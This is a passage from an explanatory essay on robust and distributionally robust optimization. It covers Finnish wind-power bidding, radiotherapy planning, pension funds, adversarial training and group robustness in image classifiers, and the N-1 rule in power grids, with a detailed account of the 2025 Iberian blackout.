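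The ambiguity set adds less caution than this. In the study's formulation, a slightly lower spot price in every hour can cost the producer as much as a rare spike. A radius of 1 allows the price to fall by €1 in every hour, which costs the producer €1 for each MWh promised. For promises above 1 MWh, no other change within that radius costs more. The robust producer therefore bids as if every spot price were €1 lower, which in the example reduces the acceptable chance of falling short from 33% to 30%.

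The study compares its robust plans only with the average forecast. Adding a plan with a radius of zero would show how much of the gain in spring 2020 came from robustness. Much of the gain may have come simply from using price data, since tripling the radius from 0.5 to 1.5 raised the gain by only 1.6 percentage points.

### What the Finnish market did next

Later events in the same market test the model on data that nobody could have used to set the radius. The up-regulation price never exceeded €4,000 in the study's data, so the model allows at most €4,800. The price reached about €5,000 on 8 September 2022, according to Fingrid (2022), the Finnish grid operator, which was running reserve power plants to keep the system in balance. A nuclear reactor had stopped while wind power was also short, according to Kauranen and Solsvik's *Finland starts two backup power plants to prevent blackouts*.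 This combination is especially bad for wind producers because they are likely to fall short when shortfalls cost the most.

Leaving the range by a few hundred euros matters little here, because a wider range wouldn't have changed the robust bid. The opponent could already cause the worst outcome by lowering the spot price.

A sharp fall in the price is more of a problem for the robust plan. On 16 June 2025, a power surplus in Finland pushed the price of balancing energy down to −€10,000 per MWh, which meant that producers with a surplus had to pay €10,000 for each extra MWh. Fingrid's *Significant Surplus in Finland's Electricity System During the Night* (2025) attributes the surplus to high production, low consumption and reduced capacity to export. The robust plan reduces shortfalls by promising less, which makes surpluses larger. If it promises 5 MWh less than another plan, a producer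 who falls short saves about €25,000 in balancing charges in an hour like the one in 2022, but a producer with a surplus pays about €50,000 more in an hour like the one in 2025.

Ordinary conditions also changed. By late 2025, the imbalance price was negative in over 40% of Finnish settlement periods, according to *Nordic electricity market Q4 2025* by eSett, the company that settles imbalances in the Nordic market. A small ball around the prices of 2017 to 2021 describes such a market poorly.

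The profit formula had become outdated even earlier. On 1 November 2021, ten months after the data end, the Nordic countries began to settle shortfalls and surpluses at a single price, as eSett's *Confirmation of Go-live of Single Price and Single Balance on 1.11.2021* records. If that price is *P*, the profit for an hour becomes

*S* × *N* + *P* × (*W* − *N*) = *N* × (*S* − *P*) + *P* × *W*.

Each extra MWh promised now changes the profit by the same amount, *S* − *P*, whether or not the wind supplies it. With only this formula changed, the robust method would promise the farm's full capacity if *S* exceeds *P* on average by more than the radius, and almost nothing otherwise. This is a wrong response, kind (d), so no radius protects against it. Aolaritei and colleagues mention adapting the method to a single price as future work.

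Fingrid announced another rule change in *Change to the price determination principle in the mFRR energy market* (2025), a new way of setting balancing prices from September 2025. Days later, it disclosed in *Error in imbalance pricing* (2025) that a wrong sign in a configuration had distorted some imbalance prices since May.

### A forecast multiplied by a thousand

In November 2023, the Finnish electricity market failed because of a mistaken offer that had little to do with the size of price movements. A company called Kinect Energy accidentally offered to sell 5,787 megawatts, about half of Finland's expected generation, in every hour of the next day at −€500. The spot price then fell to −€500 for ten hours, although temperatures were below freezing across the country and the wind was only average, according to a Finnish government note published by the Council of the European Union as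 *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023).

Kinect had meant to buy electricity. Someone had mistakenly multiplied its production forecast for a wind farm by 1,000, and a stand-in trader submitted the bid unaware of the mistake. The company lost about €50 million, according to the Finnish newspaper Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?* (roughly, "Did someone mix up kilowatts and megawatts?").

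The greater danger was to the physical supply of electricity. The market had bought power that nobody was going to produce, and at −€500 the real power stations would have had to pay to run. The Finnish government feared that they would shut down and cause a huge shortage. That evening, Fingrid's *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer* (2023) warned that the price was no longer guiding production correctly. The stations stayed ready, and Kinect bought back nearly all the missing power in later trading. *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024), from Norway's energy regulator, found no breach of the power exchange's obligations.

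A spot price of −€500 lies outside the range in the wind study. The study sets the lower limit at 0.8 times the historical minimum, a rule that makes sense only for positive prices. A very low price normally means that power is plentiful, but this one threatened to cause a shortage. Extending the range to include −€500 would not have captured that danger, because the study's model has no variable for power that exists only in a bid and no equation that makes power stations shut down when prices fall.

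The wind study's method would probably have prevented Kinect's own mistake, though not because of its ambiguity set. It bases each bid on what the farm produced in past hours with the most similar forecasts, so even an absurdly high forecast leads to a bid no larger than the highest output on record. A simple limit on the size of bids would have done the same.

### A deliberately wrong set in radiotherapy

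The wind study set its level of protection using the test data. By contrast, in part of *Robust Radiotherapy Planning with Spatially Based Uncertainty Sets*, Goldberg, Langer and Shtern (2024) deliberately gave the planner an uncertainty set that differed from the true one.

A radiotherapy planner chooses the intensity of many small beams to give every part of a tumor a high dose without damaging healthy organs. Tumor tissue with little oxygen is less sensitive to radiation, so the planner multiplies the physical dose at each point by an estimated sensitivity between 0 and 1. The planner then maximizes the lowest of these adjusted doses in the tumor. A homogeneity constraint prevents hot spots by limiting the ratio between the highest and lowest adjusted doses.

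Sensitivity estimates come from scans and can be quite inaccurate. The simplest uncertainty set is a box, which lets each point's sensitivity differ from its estimate by up to δ, independently of the others. Goldberg and colleagues add a limit on how much the sensitivities of two points can differ, which is tighter for points closer together. They fitted this limit to one brain cancer patient's scan, in which the tumor covers 32,367 points.

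Suppose two neighboring points both have an estimated sensitivity of 0.9, and δ is 0.1. The box allows one to be 1.0 and the other 0.8, so their adjusted doses can differ by a factor of 1.25 even if they receive the same physical dose. A planner using the box has to accept a ratio of at least 1.25 to treat the tumor at all. If neighbors can differ by at most 0.05, the worst ratio is 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06, and the planner can require a much more even dose.

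Goldberg and colleagues then evaluated each plan by its worst result over the true set. Using the wrong limit on differences between points reduced the lowest adjusted dose by up to 1.1 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose, and using the wrong δ reduced it by up to 0.5 Gy. Doses in the study are mostly around 50 to 65 Gy. Underestimating δ also raised the ratio between the highest and lowest doses by up to 0.03. The unprotected plan's ratio was up to 0.06 worse than the spatial plans' ratio.

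In another test, the set was so narrow that it excluded the sensitivities measured in the scan. If those measurements were exactly right, the plan's lowest dose would be only about 0.8 Gy below the best possible, except when the planner demanded a very even dose. This is good evidence that protection can extend to outcomes outside the set but near it.

The box did much worse, although it contains every outcome in the spatial set with the same δ. For some levels of homogeneity, its plan delivered a lower dose than the unprotected plan. When the measured sensitivities were correct, its lowest dose could be 25 Gy below that of the unprotected plan, compared with at most 5 Gy for the spatial plans. The box plans were also unstable. In one case, relaxing the permitted ratio from 1.3603 to 1.3607 raised the lowest dose from 37.4 to 55.1 Gy. A larger set can therefore harm the patient, because the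 planner has to relax one requirement to satisfy another under combinations of sensitivities that never occur.

The misspecification tests cover kinds (a) and (b), since the size of the errors and their dependence both differ from what the planner assumed. But the tests all use the same equations to convert beam intensity into physical dose, so they don't cover errors in that conversion. The results are also calculations for one patient's tumor, not treatment outcomes.

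### Pension funds and simulated markets

In *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets in Distributionally Robust Asset Liability Management*, Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi (2026) plan the investments and contributions of a pension fund modeled on the Canada Pension Plan. They minimize what workers and employers pay in while keeping the funding ratio, which is the fund's assets divided by the present value of the pensions it owes, at 1.05 or higher.

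Ghahtarani and colleagues model the future as four market scenarios, from steady growth to a volatile decline. Stochastic programming assigns one probability to each scenario. The mixture set contains all weighted averages of several lists of probabilities, and the box set lets each probability vary within a range. Both sets keep the same four scenarios, while the Wasserstein set also allows returns that appear in none of them.

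They tested the four plans on 1,000 simulated scenarios. The table gives the contribution rate each plan required, as a share of wages, and its averages over 11 periods.

| Plan | Contribution rate | Funding ratio | Return per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | 3.4% | 0.87 | 0.06% |
| Mixture set | 5.4% | 0.97 | 0.35% |
| Box set | 6.4% | 1.01 | 1.40% |
| Wasserstein set | 6.1% | 1.05 | 1.85% |

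The Wasserstein plan did best, but its average funding ratio of 1.048 was just below the required minimum. It also collected almost twice as much money as the stochastic plan, which would raise the funding ratio under any investment strategy. A fairer comparison would raise the stochastic plan's target to about 1.08, so that both plans required roughly the same contributions.

Contributions don't explain the higher returns, which may reflect better diversification. By a standard measure of concentration, the box and Wasserstein portfolios were as diversified as equal holdings in about seven assets, compared with between four and five for the stochastic plan. Diversification could also help in a crisis the model leaves out.

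Some of the study's numbers may be unreliable. The stochastic plan's contribution rate of 3.4% is below the study's stated minimum of 5%, and one list of probabilities for the mixture set adds up to 0.86 instead of 1. The significance tests also assume that the 11 periods are independent, although each period's assets depend on the previous period's.

The test scenarios may include returns outside the four that the planner used, so this is partly a test of kind (a). But the scenarios come from assumed distributions of returns, and the pensions owed are fixed in advance. None of the 1,000 scenarios includes retirees living longer than expected or a government changing the rules. Lifespans and rules are missing variables, kind (c), so the study can't show which plan would perform best if they changed.

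### Why a simulator can't test a failure it leaves out

Replaying real data has an advantage over simulation here because the data can contain the effects of causes that nobody modeled. Power station outages and grid faults caused many of the largest Finnish price spikes. The bidding model includes neither, but the test could still include their effects because the market recorded the prices they changed. But a replay keeps the recorded prices fixed, whatever the producer bids, so it could have been used to calculate the cost of Kinect's shortfall but not the collapse in the spot price that the bid caused.

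A simulator produces only the failures that its developers wrote into it. Suppose the operator in the two-buffer example tests plans with a simulator that includes generation losses but not voltage disturbances. The simulator can draw losses larger than the planner assumed, or make several power stations fail together. These are useful tests of kinds (a) and (b), and may well show that 8 units of reserve are too few.

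In the same simulator, a plan with 8 units of reserve and no headroom has the same failures as one with 8 units of reserve and 5 of headroom. The first plan costs 8 and the second costs 13. Because the test misses the problem, it makes the headroom look useless, and an operator who chooses by test results will remove it.

Running more simulations makes this evidence look stronger. If a plan completes 10,000 independent runs without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that its failure rate in the simulator is below about 0.03%. With a million such runs, the limit falls to 0.0003%. Neither figure includes voltage failures, which might occur every year.

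Testers can do better by giving the simulator something they withhold from the planner, as Goldberg and colleagues did with the size and shape of the set. For example, they could simulate voltage disturbances but leave them out of the planner's model. The plan without headroom would then fail at the first disturbance. This tests a missing variable, but only one the testers already know about, and the ranking of the plans depends on which variable they withhold.

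## Tests in machine learning

In machine learning, researchers can easily withhold disturbances from the planner. They train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "dog" or "ship", to withstand one stated set of disturbances, then measure its accuracy under others. Mistakes in the test harm nobody, and thousands of pictures give thousands of results. A classifier trained in the ordinary way serves as the nominal plan.

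*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) sorts robustness tests by how much the trainer knows about the test disturbances in advance. A full-knowledge test uses exactly the disturbances the classifier was trained on, a partial-knowledge test adds others, and a no-knowledge test uses only others. A full-knowledge test therefore can't show how the classifier handles disturbances that its training left out.

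### Adversarial training

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier mistake one object for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the defense against such changes as robust optimization. Their method, adversarial training, solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

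Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. The opponent may add any change δ from *S*, an uncertainty set around each picture.

The most common choice of *S* lets every color value in the picture change by up to a fixed amount, such as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This set is a box, like Soyster's. Another choice limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which makes the set a ball, similar to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoid.

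In a linear program, duality finds the opponent's best move exactly. This doesn't work for neural networks, so the trainer searches for a harmful change to a picture. The search starts at a random point in *S* and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the nearest point of *S* whenever it leaves. The trainer then adjusts the network to classify the altered picture correctly.

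The guarantee is weaker than in ordinary robust optimization, because a better search might find a worse change. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 searches from random starting points on each of several pictures and found very similar losses, with no outliers, which suggests that more searches of this type would be unlikely to find a much worse change.

### Disturbances the classifier never saw

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on pictures from 100 categories, each against one of eight attacks. They then tested how well box and ball training protected against the six other attacks. These included warping the picture, altering its JPEG-compressed form, and covering it with artificial fog or snow, each adjusted to do as much damage as possible.

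The score compares a network's performance against an attack with that of a network trained against the same attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if its trainer had known about the attack in advance.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against box attacks | Average score against six held-back attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Box, changes up to 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
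| Box, changes up to 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Box, changes up to 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Box, changes up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Ball, second-largest size | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Protection carries over to attacks left out of training. Training against perturbations within a small box triples the network's score on these attacks and lowers its ordinary accuracy by about 3 points. Training against perturbations within a ball raises the score to about half of what training on the attacks themselves would have achieved.

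Enlarging the box from 4 to 16 reduces protection against held-back attacks, even though the larger box contains every change in the smaller one. A trainer who tested only with box attacks would see the score rise from 72.1 to 89.1 and conclude that the network had become safer. Bertsimas and Sim's investor similarly gave up diversification when the budget of uncertainty rose from 40 to 41.

Adding a second set to the training doesn't help much either. Training on box and ball attacks together took twice as much computation as training on ball attacks alone, and the score reached only 50.9.

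Results differ widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. The 2023 revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, uses 1,000 categories and eight held-back attacks, and reports plain accuracy instead of a score. On ResNet-50, a standard network, ball training raised accuracy from 0% to 39.7% against the JPEG attack, but only from 0% to 0.3% against one that overlays colored polygons. The average over all eight attacks rose from 1.6% to 13.9%.

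This protection lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.1% to 56.1%. If all mistakes are equally bad and the only attacks are unforeseen ones like these, the protection reduces the total number of mistakes only when attackers alter more than about 62% of the pictures.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures can be reduced, however. On a smaller set of pictures, Kaufmann and colleagues combined box training with PixMix, a method that blends other images into the training pictures. Average accuracy against the held-back attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 89.3% to 91.4%.

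Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The defenses had made progress on average, but every network did worse than random guessing against the attack it handled worst.

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) also finds adversarial training effective mainly against the type of attack used in training. Although it argues for a rival defense, which tries to clean a picture before classifying it, it reports that adversarially trained networks hold up better than earlier cleaning methods when attackers use a different search method within the same set. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to update a defended network when a new attack appears, which can help only against later uses of that attack.

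### Protecting the groups on a list

Many classifiers fail even without an attacker because they rely on a pattern that usually holds. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A network can classify most of these pictures correctly by relying on the background, but it will then misclassify a bird on an unusual background, such as a duck in a forest.

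Their remedy, group DRO, requires a label for each training picture that records its group, such as "waterbird on land". Training then solves

min over θ of [ max over groups *g* of the average loss in group *g* ].

This is distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with an ambiguity set that contains every mixture of the listed groups, since the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group.

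The method was applied to the Waterbirds task, to judging hair color in celebrity photographs (CelebA), and to deciding whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI). In the table, "balanced" training draws from every group equally often.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, balanced | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
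| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO greatly improved accuracy for the worst-off group but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image tasks, balanced training also achieved most of the gain, so knowing the groups mattered more there than the worst-case objective. On MultiNLI, only group DRO helped.

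These gains depend on strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Without it, a large network can memorize every training picture. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, so the robust objective has almost nothing left to improve. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on CelebA's worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by penalizing large weights heavily or by stopping the training early. With the heavy penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy on that group. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%, so regularization alone did not help.

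Sagawa and colleagues tested what happens when the trainer draws the wrong groups. They used CelebA, where the troublesome pattern is that few blond people in the photographs are men. They replaced the label for gender with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still twice that of ordinary training.

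This protection extends beyond the stated list, but lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs. The test shows that a rough description of the right problem can be enough to provide protection. It doesn't cover cases where the trainer has no idea which pattern the network relies on.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation picture, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that it is common to have no group labels at all. Some later methods train without them, but according to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even these methods use group labels to choose the final network.

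Listing every suspicious pattern is impractical. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) warns that the groups shrink as the suspected patterns multiply. Each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and the smallest group in Waterbirds already contains only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

### Ordinary training on unseen domains

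A harder test, called domain generalization, removes a whole group from training. Each group is a domain, meaning a source or style of data, such as photographs, cartoons or sketches. A network trains on several domains and then has to classify pictures from one that was left out.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to perform well on unseen domains or on the worst domain, including group DRO. Every method had the same networks, the same amount of tuning and, on most datasets, the same random cropping and recoloring of pictures. The comparison used seven datasets and 45,900 trained networks.

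Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains, compared with 67.2% for the best method and 65.5% for group DRO. About three-quarters of group DRO's shortfall against ordinary training came from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%. The two were nearly equal on the other six datasets, so these results don't show that group DRO usually does harm.

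Group DRO's ambiguity set helps explain this result. The set contains only mixtures of the training domains, and no mixture of photographs, cartoons and paintings includes sketches.

The way researchers choose a method's settings can matter as much as the method itself. Invariant risk minimization, one of the eight methods, looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested it on handwritten digits whose color is a misleading clue. It scored 51.8% when settings were chosen on the training domains, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training. When settings were chosen on pictures from the hidden domain, it scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. In this test, the method gave more protection than ordinary training only when its settings were chosen using examples of the disturbance.

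Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open the possibility that some method can beat ordinary training. Each method assumes that something stays the same across domains, and the trainer can't check that assumption in advance. They doubt that anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognize cartoons. Their finding has lasted, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits it with turning the field's attention to careful evaluation.

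### Does broad pretraining do more?

Since 2020, most researchers have started from a foundation model instead of training only on small datasets. A foundation model is a large network already trained on a huge and varied collection, often hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that newer methods therefore try to preserve what the model has already learned instead of extracting general features from a few domains. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) notes that foundation models now do well on tests like DomainNet without further training.

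Kaufmann and colleagues compared networks of the same size against the held-back attacks. A ConvNeXt network with 89 million parameters scored 9.7% on average. A newer version, with additional pretraining and a changed layer, scored 14.9%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 83.8% to 84.9%. Box training gave more protection, raising the older design's score to 22.3%, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 76.1%.

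DINOv2, a larger network with very broad pretraining and no adversarial training, has the highest average in the main comparison, at 27.7%. The best box-trained network, a ViT-base, averages 25.8%, but the two are strong against different attacks.

| Held-back attack | Box-trained ViT-base | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| Snow | 27.1% | 14.2% |
| Warping | 26.3% | 42.6% |
| Colored polygons | 8.1% | 46.2% |

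Pretraining has the stronger record on new styles of picture, but much of its success may come from training data that already included those styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined CLIP, a widely used model that learns from pictures and their captions. In a training collection of about 200 million pictures, at least 16 million (7.9%) were drawings, paintings or similar renditions, compared with at least about 5,000 in ImageNet, the standard dataset of the previous generation. A version of CLIP trained on 57 million photographs alone did noticeably worse on renditions.

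*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely CLIP's internal representation of each test picture matched its representation of the correct label before any further training. The closeness of this match predicted the final accuracy well. Even after training with the latest methods, accuracy could be almost zero on pictures with a very poor match, while it was nearly perfect on those with a good match. Recent methods did no better than older ones on the poorly matched pictures. Some of those pictures may be hard to recognize or wrongly labeled, so they are a harsh test of the methods.

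Pretraining therefore seems to protect mainly by reducing the number of things the model has never seen. This may be good enough for someone who only needs the classifier to work, and nobody has to name the disturbances in advance. But pretraining also makes tests harder to trust. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that test data often leak into the training collections. It also warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore differences between domains could make it forget useful features.

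Further training can lose the benefit of pretraining in other ways. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), simply continuing to train a pretrained model on medical images from the available sources gave worse results on every dataset than a method that left the model's features fixed.

### What applies to infrastructure

The percentages in these tests don't apply to power grids. A classifier has no physical buffers, and adversarial training instead changes which features the network relies on. A grid operator can often check the carry-over condition in advance, but nobody could have calculated before the tests that box training would help against JPEG attacks and do little against colored polygons.

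The attacks are also harsher than most accidents because they search for the network's weak points. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the same distortions had only a moderate effect without this search. Storm damage isn't aimed at the weakest line, so these figures are probably too pessimistic for weather, though less so for sabotage. The tests on groups and domains involve no attacker, so they are the closer comparison for accidents.

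Machine learning tests also have far larger samples than records of major blackouts do. If a classifier gets 28% of 5,000 independent test pictures right, its true accuracy is known to within about 1.2 percentage points. A grid operator who sees one major blackout in 20 years would need millennia to collect comparable evidence, and the grid would change many times over that period.

Two lessons hold despite these differences. First, a plan can do better on the cases it lists while doing worse on everything else, as happened when the box grew from 4 to 16. An operator who judges security only by the listed contingencies could not detect this. Second, a worst-case objective has no effect once every plan under consideration passes every listed case, as happened with the networks that had memorized their training pictures.

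An operator could also copy the experimental design at little cost, by planning against part of the contingency list and then simulating the rest.

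## Power grids run to a list of contingencies

Power grids provide the longest practical record of planning against a list of failures. Operators have applied the N-1 rule for decades, and blackouts show where it fell short. This record tests list-based protection but not distributionally robust optimization (DRO), because the operators of the Spanish, Virginian and Texan grids did not use DRO to schedule them.

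The record is also biased toward failures, because investigators write hundreds of pages about a blackout and nothing about the thousands of days on which a line trips and no customer notices. Keith Bell, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), puts the average at one or two major outages a year worldwide. We can therefore use blackouts to study how contingency lists fail, but not to estimate how often they do.

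### Dispatch that must survive each listed outage

Dispatch is the decision about how much each power station produces. Security-constrained dispatch looks for the cheapest output that meets demand and keeps every line within its limit, both now and after any single outage on the list. For line *l* and listed outage *k*, the constraint is

|*f*ₗ + *d*ₗₖ*f*ₖ| ≤ *F*ₗ.

Here *f*ₗ and *f*ₖ are the flows on lines *l* and *k* while both are in service, *d*ₗₖ is the share of line *k*'s flow that shifts to line *l* when *k* fails, and *F*ₗ is the limit on line *l*.

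Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts (MW). A distant power station sells power at €20 per megawatt-hour and reaches the town over two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. A local station charges €50 per megawatt-hour. Without the N-1 rule, the town imports all 150 MW for €3,000 an hour, with 75 MW on each line. If one line fails, the other has to carry 150 MW, so it trips too and the town loses power. With the rule, imports can't exceed 100 MW. The town buys the other 50 MW locally, pays €4,500 an hour in total, and keeps its power if either line fails.

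This is robust optimization over a finite uncertainty set, and the extra €1,500 an hour is the price of robustness. Software can handle the worst case without duality by writing out one copy of the constraints for each entry on the list.

Lists stay short partly because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 single outages, about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Protecting against combined outages also becomes expensive. To withstand the loss of both lines, the town would have to buy all its power locally, for €7,500 an hour.

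The constraint covers only the flow of active power, the kind that does useful work, so operators check voltages separately. As Albustami and Taha point out in *The Iberian Blackout*, standard control-room software works through the contingency list and checks transmission voltages once the grid has settled after each outage. It does not consider the settings of overvoltage relays, the devices inside a power plant that automatically disconnect it when its own voltage gets too high.

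### The Iberian blackout

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarizes the final report on the blackout, which ENTSO-E's expert panel published in March 2026. On the morning of 28 April 2025, wind and solar output was normal for the season and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. According to EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, the grid had enough reserve to cover the loss of two nuclear units, or about 2,000 MW. It also had plenty of inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows any change in frequency.

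The trouble started between 12:03 and 12:08, when power on the peninsula swung back and forth about 0.63 times a second. The panel traced this oscillation to converters in one area of southern Spain. Converters are the electronics that connect equipment such as solar plants to the grid. Between 12:19 and 12:22, large parts of the European grid swung against each other in a slower oscillation, once every five seconds.

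Spanish and French operators responded by cutting exports and reconnecting transmission lines. This damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power, and its net production is roughly

*B* × *V*² − *X* × *I*²,

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are fixed properties of the line. Halving the current cuts the absorption by three-quarters and leaves the production almost unchanged. Lower exports reduced the current on some lines, and each reconnected line added production of its own. The surplus reactive power pushed the voltage up.

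Operators could have absorbed the surplus with shunt reactors, large coils built for this purpose. But they had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and reconnecting them required a manual decision and took time. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E.

Most of the remaining absorption came from equipment that didn't respond to voltage. According to figures Albustami and Taha take from the panel's report, renewable plants in southern Spain were absorbing 2,300 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power), the connected reactors 1,300 and conventional power stations only 74. Spanish rules required the renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced. Whenever their output fell, their absorption fell too, however high the voltage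 was.

The collapse took less than 90 seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar units by another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, which disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
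| 12:33:19 | Spanish and Portuguese generators start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. Their loss raised the voltage at other plants. Relays then disconnected those plants too, which removed more absorption. Rooftop solar systems, which the operators mostly could not see, also switched off as the voltage rose.

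When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400-kilovolt (kV) network there was at 417.9 kV, within the usual European limit of 420 kV. The relay that tripped it was on the transformer's other side, where the voltage was higher relative to its normal level. An operator watching only the 400 kV side would have seen an acceptable voltage.

More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 hours in parts of Spain.

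### Defenses against the wrong failure

The emergency systems in both countries worked as designed. When the frequency falls, they disconnect customers in stages to match demand to generation. This is the right response to a power shortage, but it also reduces the current on the lines, which raises the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such schemes sometimes make overvoltage worse. The panel concluded that the plans were not equipped to stop a fast cascade driven by overvoltage.

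The panel's simulations showed that more reactive power margin could have prevented the cascade, but much higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe. Spain eventually lost more than 2,500 MW of generation, more than its 2,000 MW reserve could cover, but rising voltage caused most of that loss. In terms of the two-buffer example, the operator had prepared for losses of generation but had too little voltage headroom.

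Spanish rules allowed the 400-kV network to reach 435 kV at times, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of at most 5 kV between the highest permitted voltage and the point at which plants could lawfully disconnect, and no margin for some plants. The panel recommended that Spain apply the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe, which would widen the margin to at least 15 kV.

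Some of the headroom existed but could not be used in time. The panel found that manual switching could not have helped in the final 38 seconds. A reserve floor for voltage control that counted every installed reactor would have included the disconnected ones, so a useful floor would have to specify how quickly the equipment must respond.

### Whether the event exceeded N-1

Red Eléctrica argues that a series of circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It blames generators for absorbing too little reactive power, and says that some plants disconnected while the voltage at their connection points was still within the range they had to tolerate. It maintains that its own reactors worked correctly.

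Two large utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, which draws attention to the operator's scheduling. EPRI says it does not assign blame, but its observations reflect poorly on the operator. The number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. One unit became unavailable the night before and the operator did not replace it. MIT's *3 questions shedding light why power grids go dark* also reports that the operator went ahead with nine of the ten conventional generators it had arranged to control reactive power. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, mainly of reactors and lines, and describes overvoltage as a persistent problem on the Spanish grid.

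The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. The reactive output of several large conventional generators matched the required value less than 75% of the time, and overvoltage relays at some plants were set below the permitted thresholds. But the panel also criticized the rules, the manual reactors and the wide voltage range. Assigning liability was outside its mandate.

Red Eléctrica's argument about N-1 depends on counting the disconnections as separate events. Together they were larger than any single listed outage, but the first trip, in Granada, removed only 355 MW, about a third of a nuclear unit. The N-1 rule is meant to prevent one such loss from causing another. To the extent that the Granada trip set off the later ones, they were part of the grid's response to a single small contingency, and the grid was not N-1 secure, even if calculations showed that it was.

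Red Eléctrica could reasonably defend itself against blame by saying that no calculation can allow for plants that break the rules. But the risk was still of kind (d), a wrong response, and a longer list of outages would not have corrected it.

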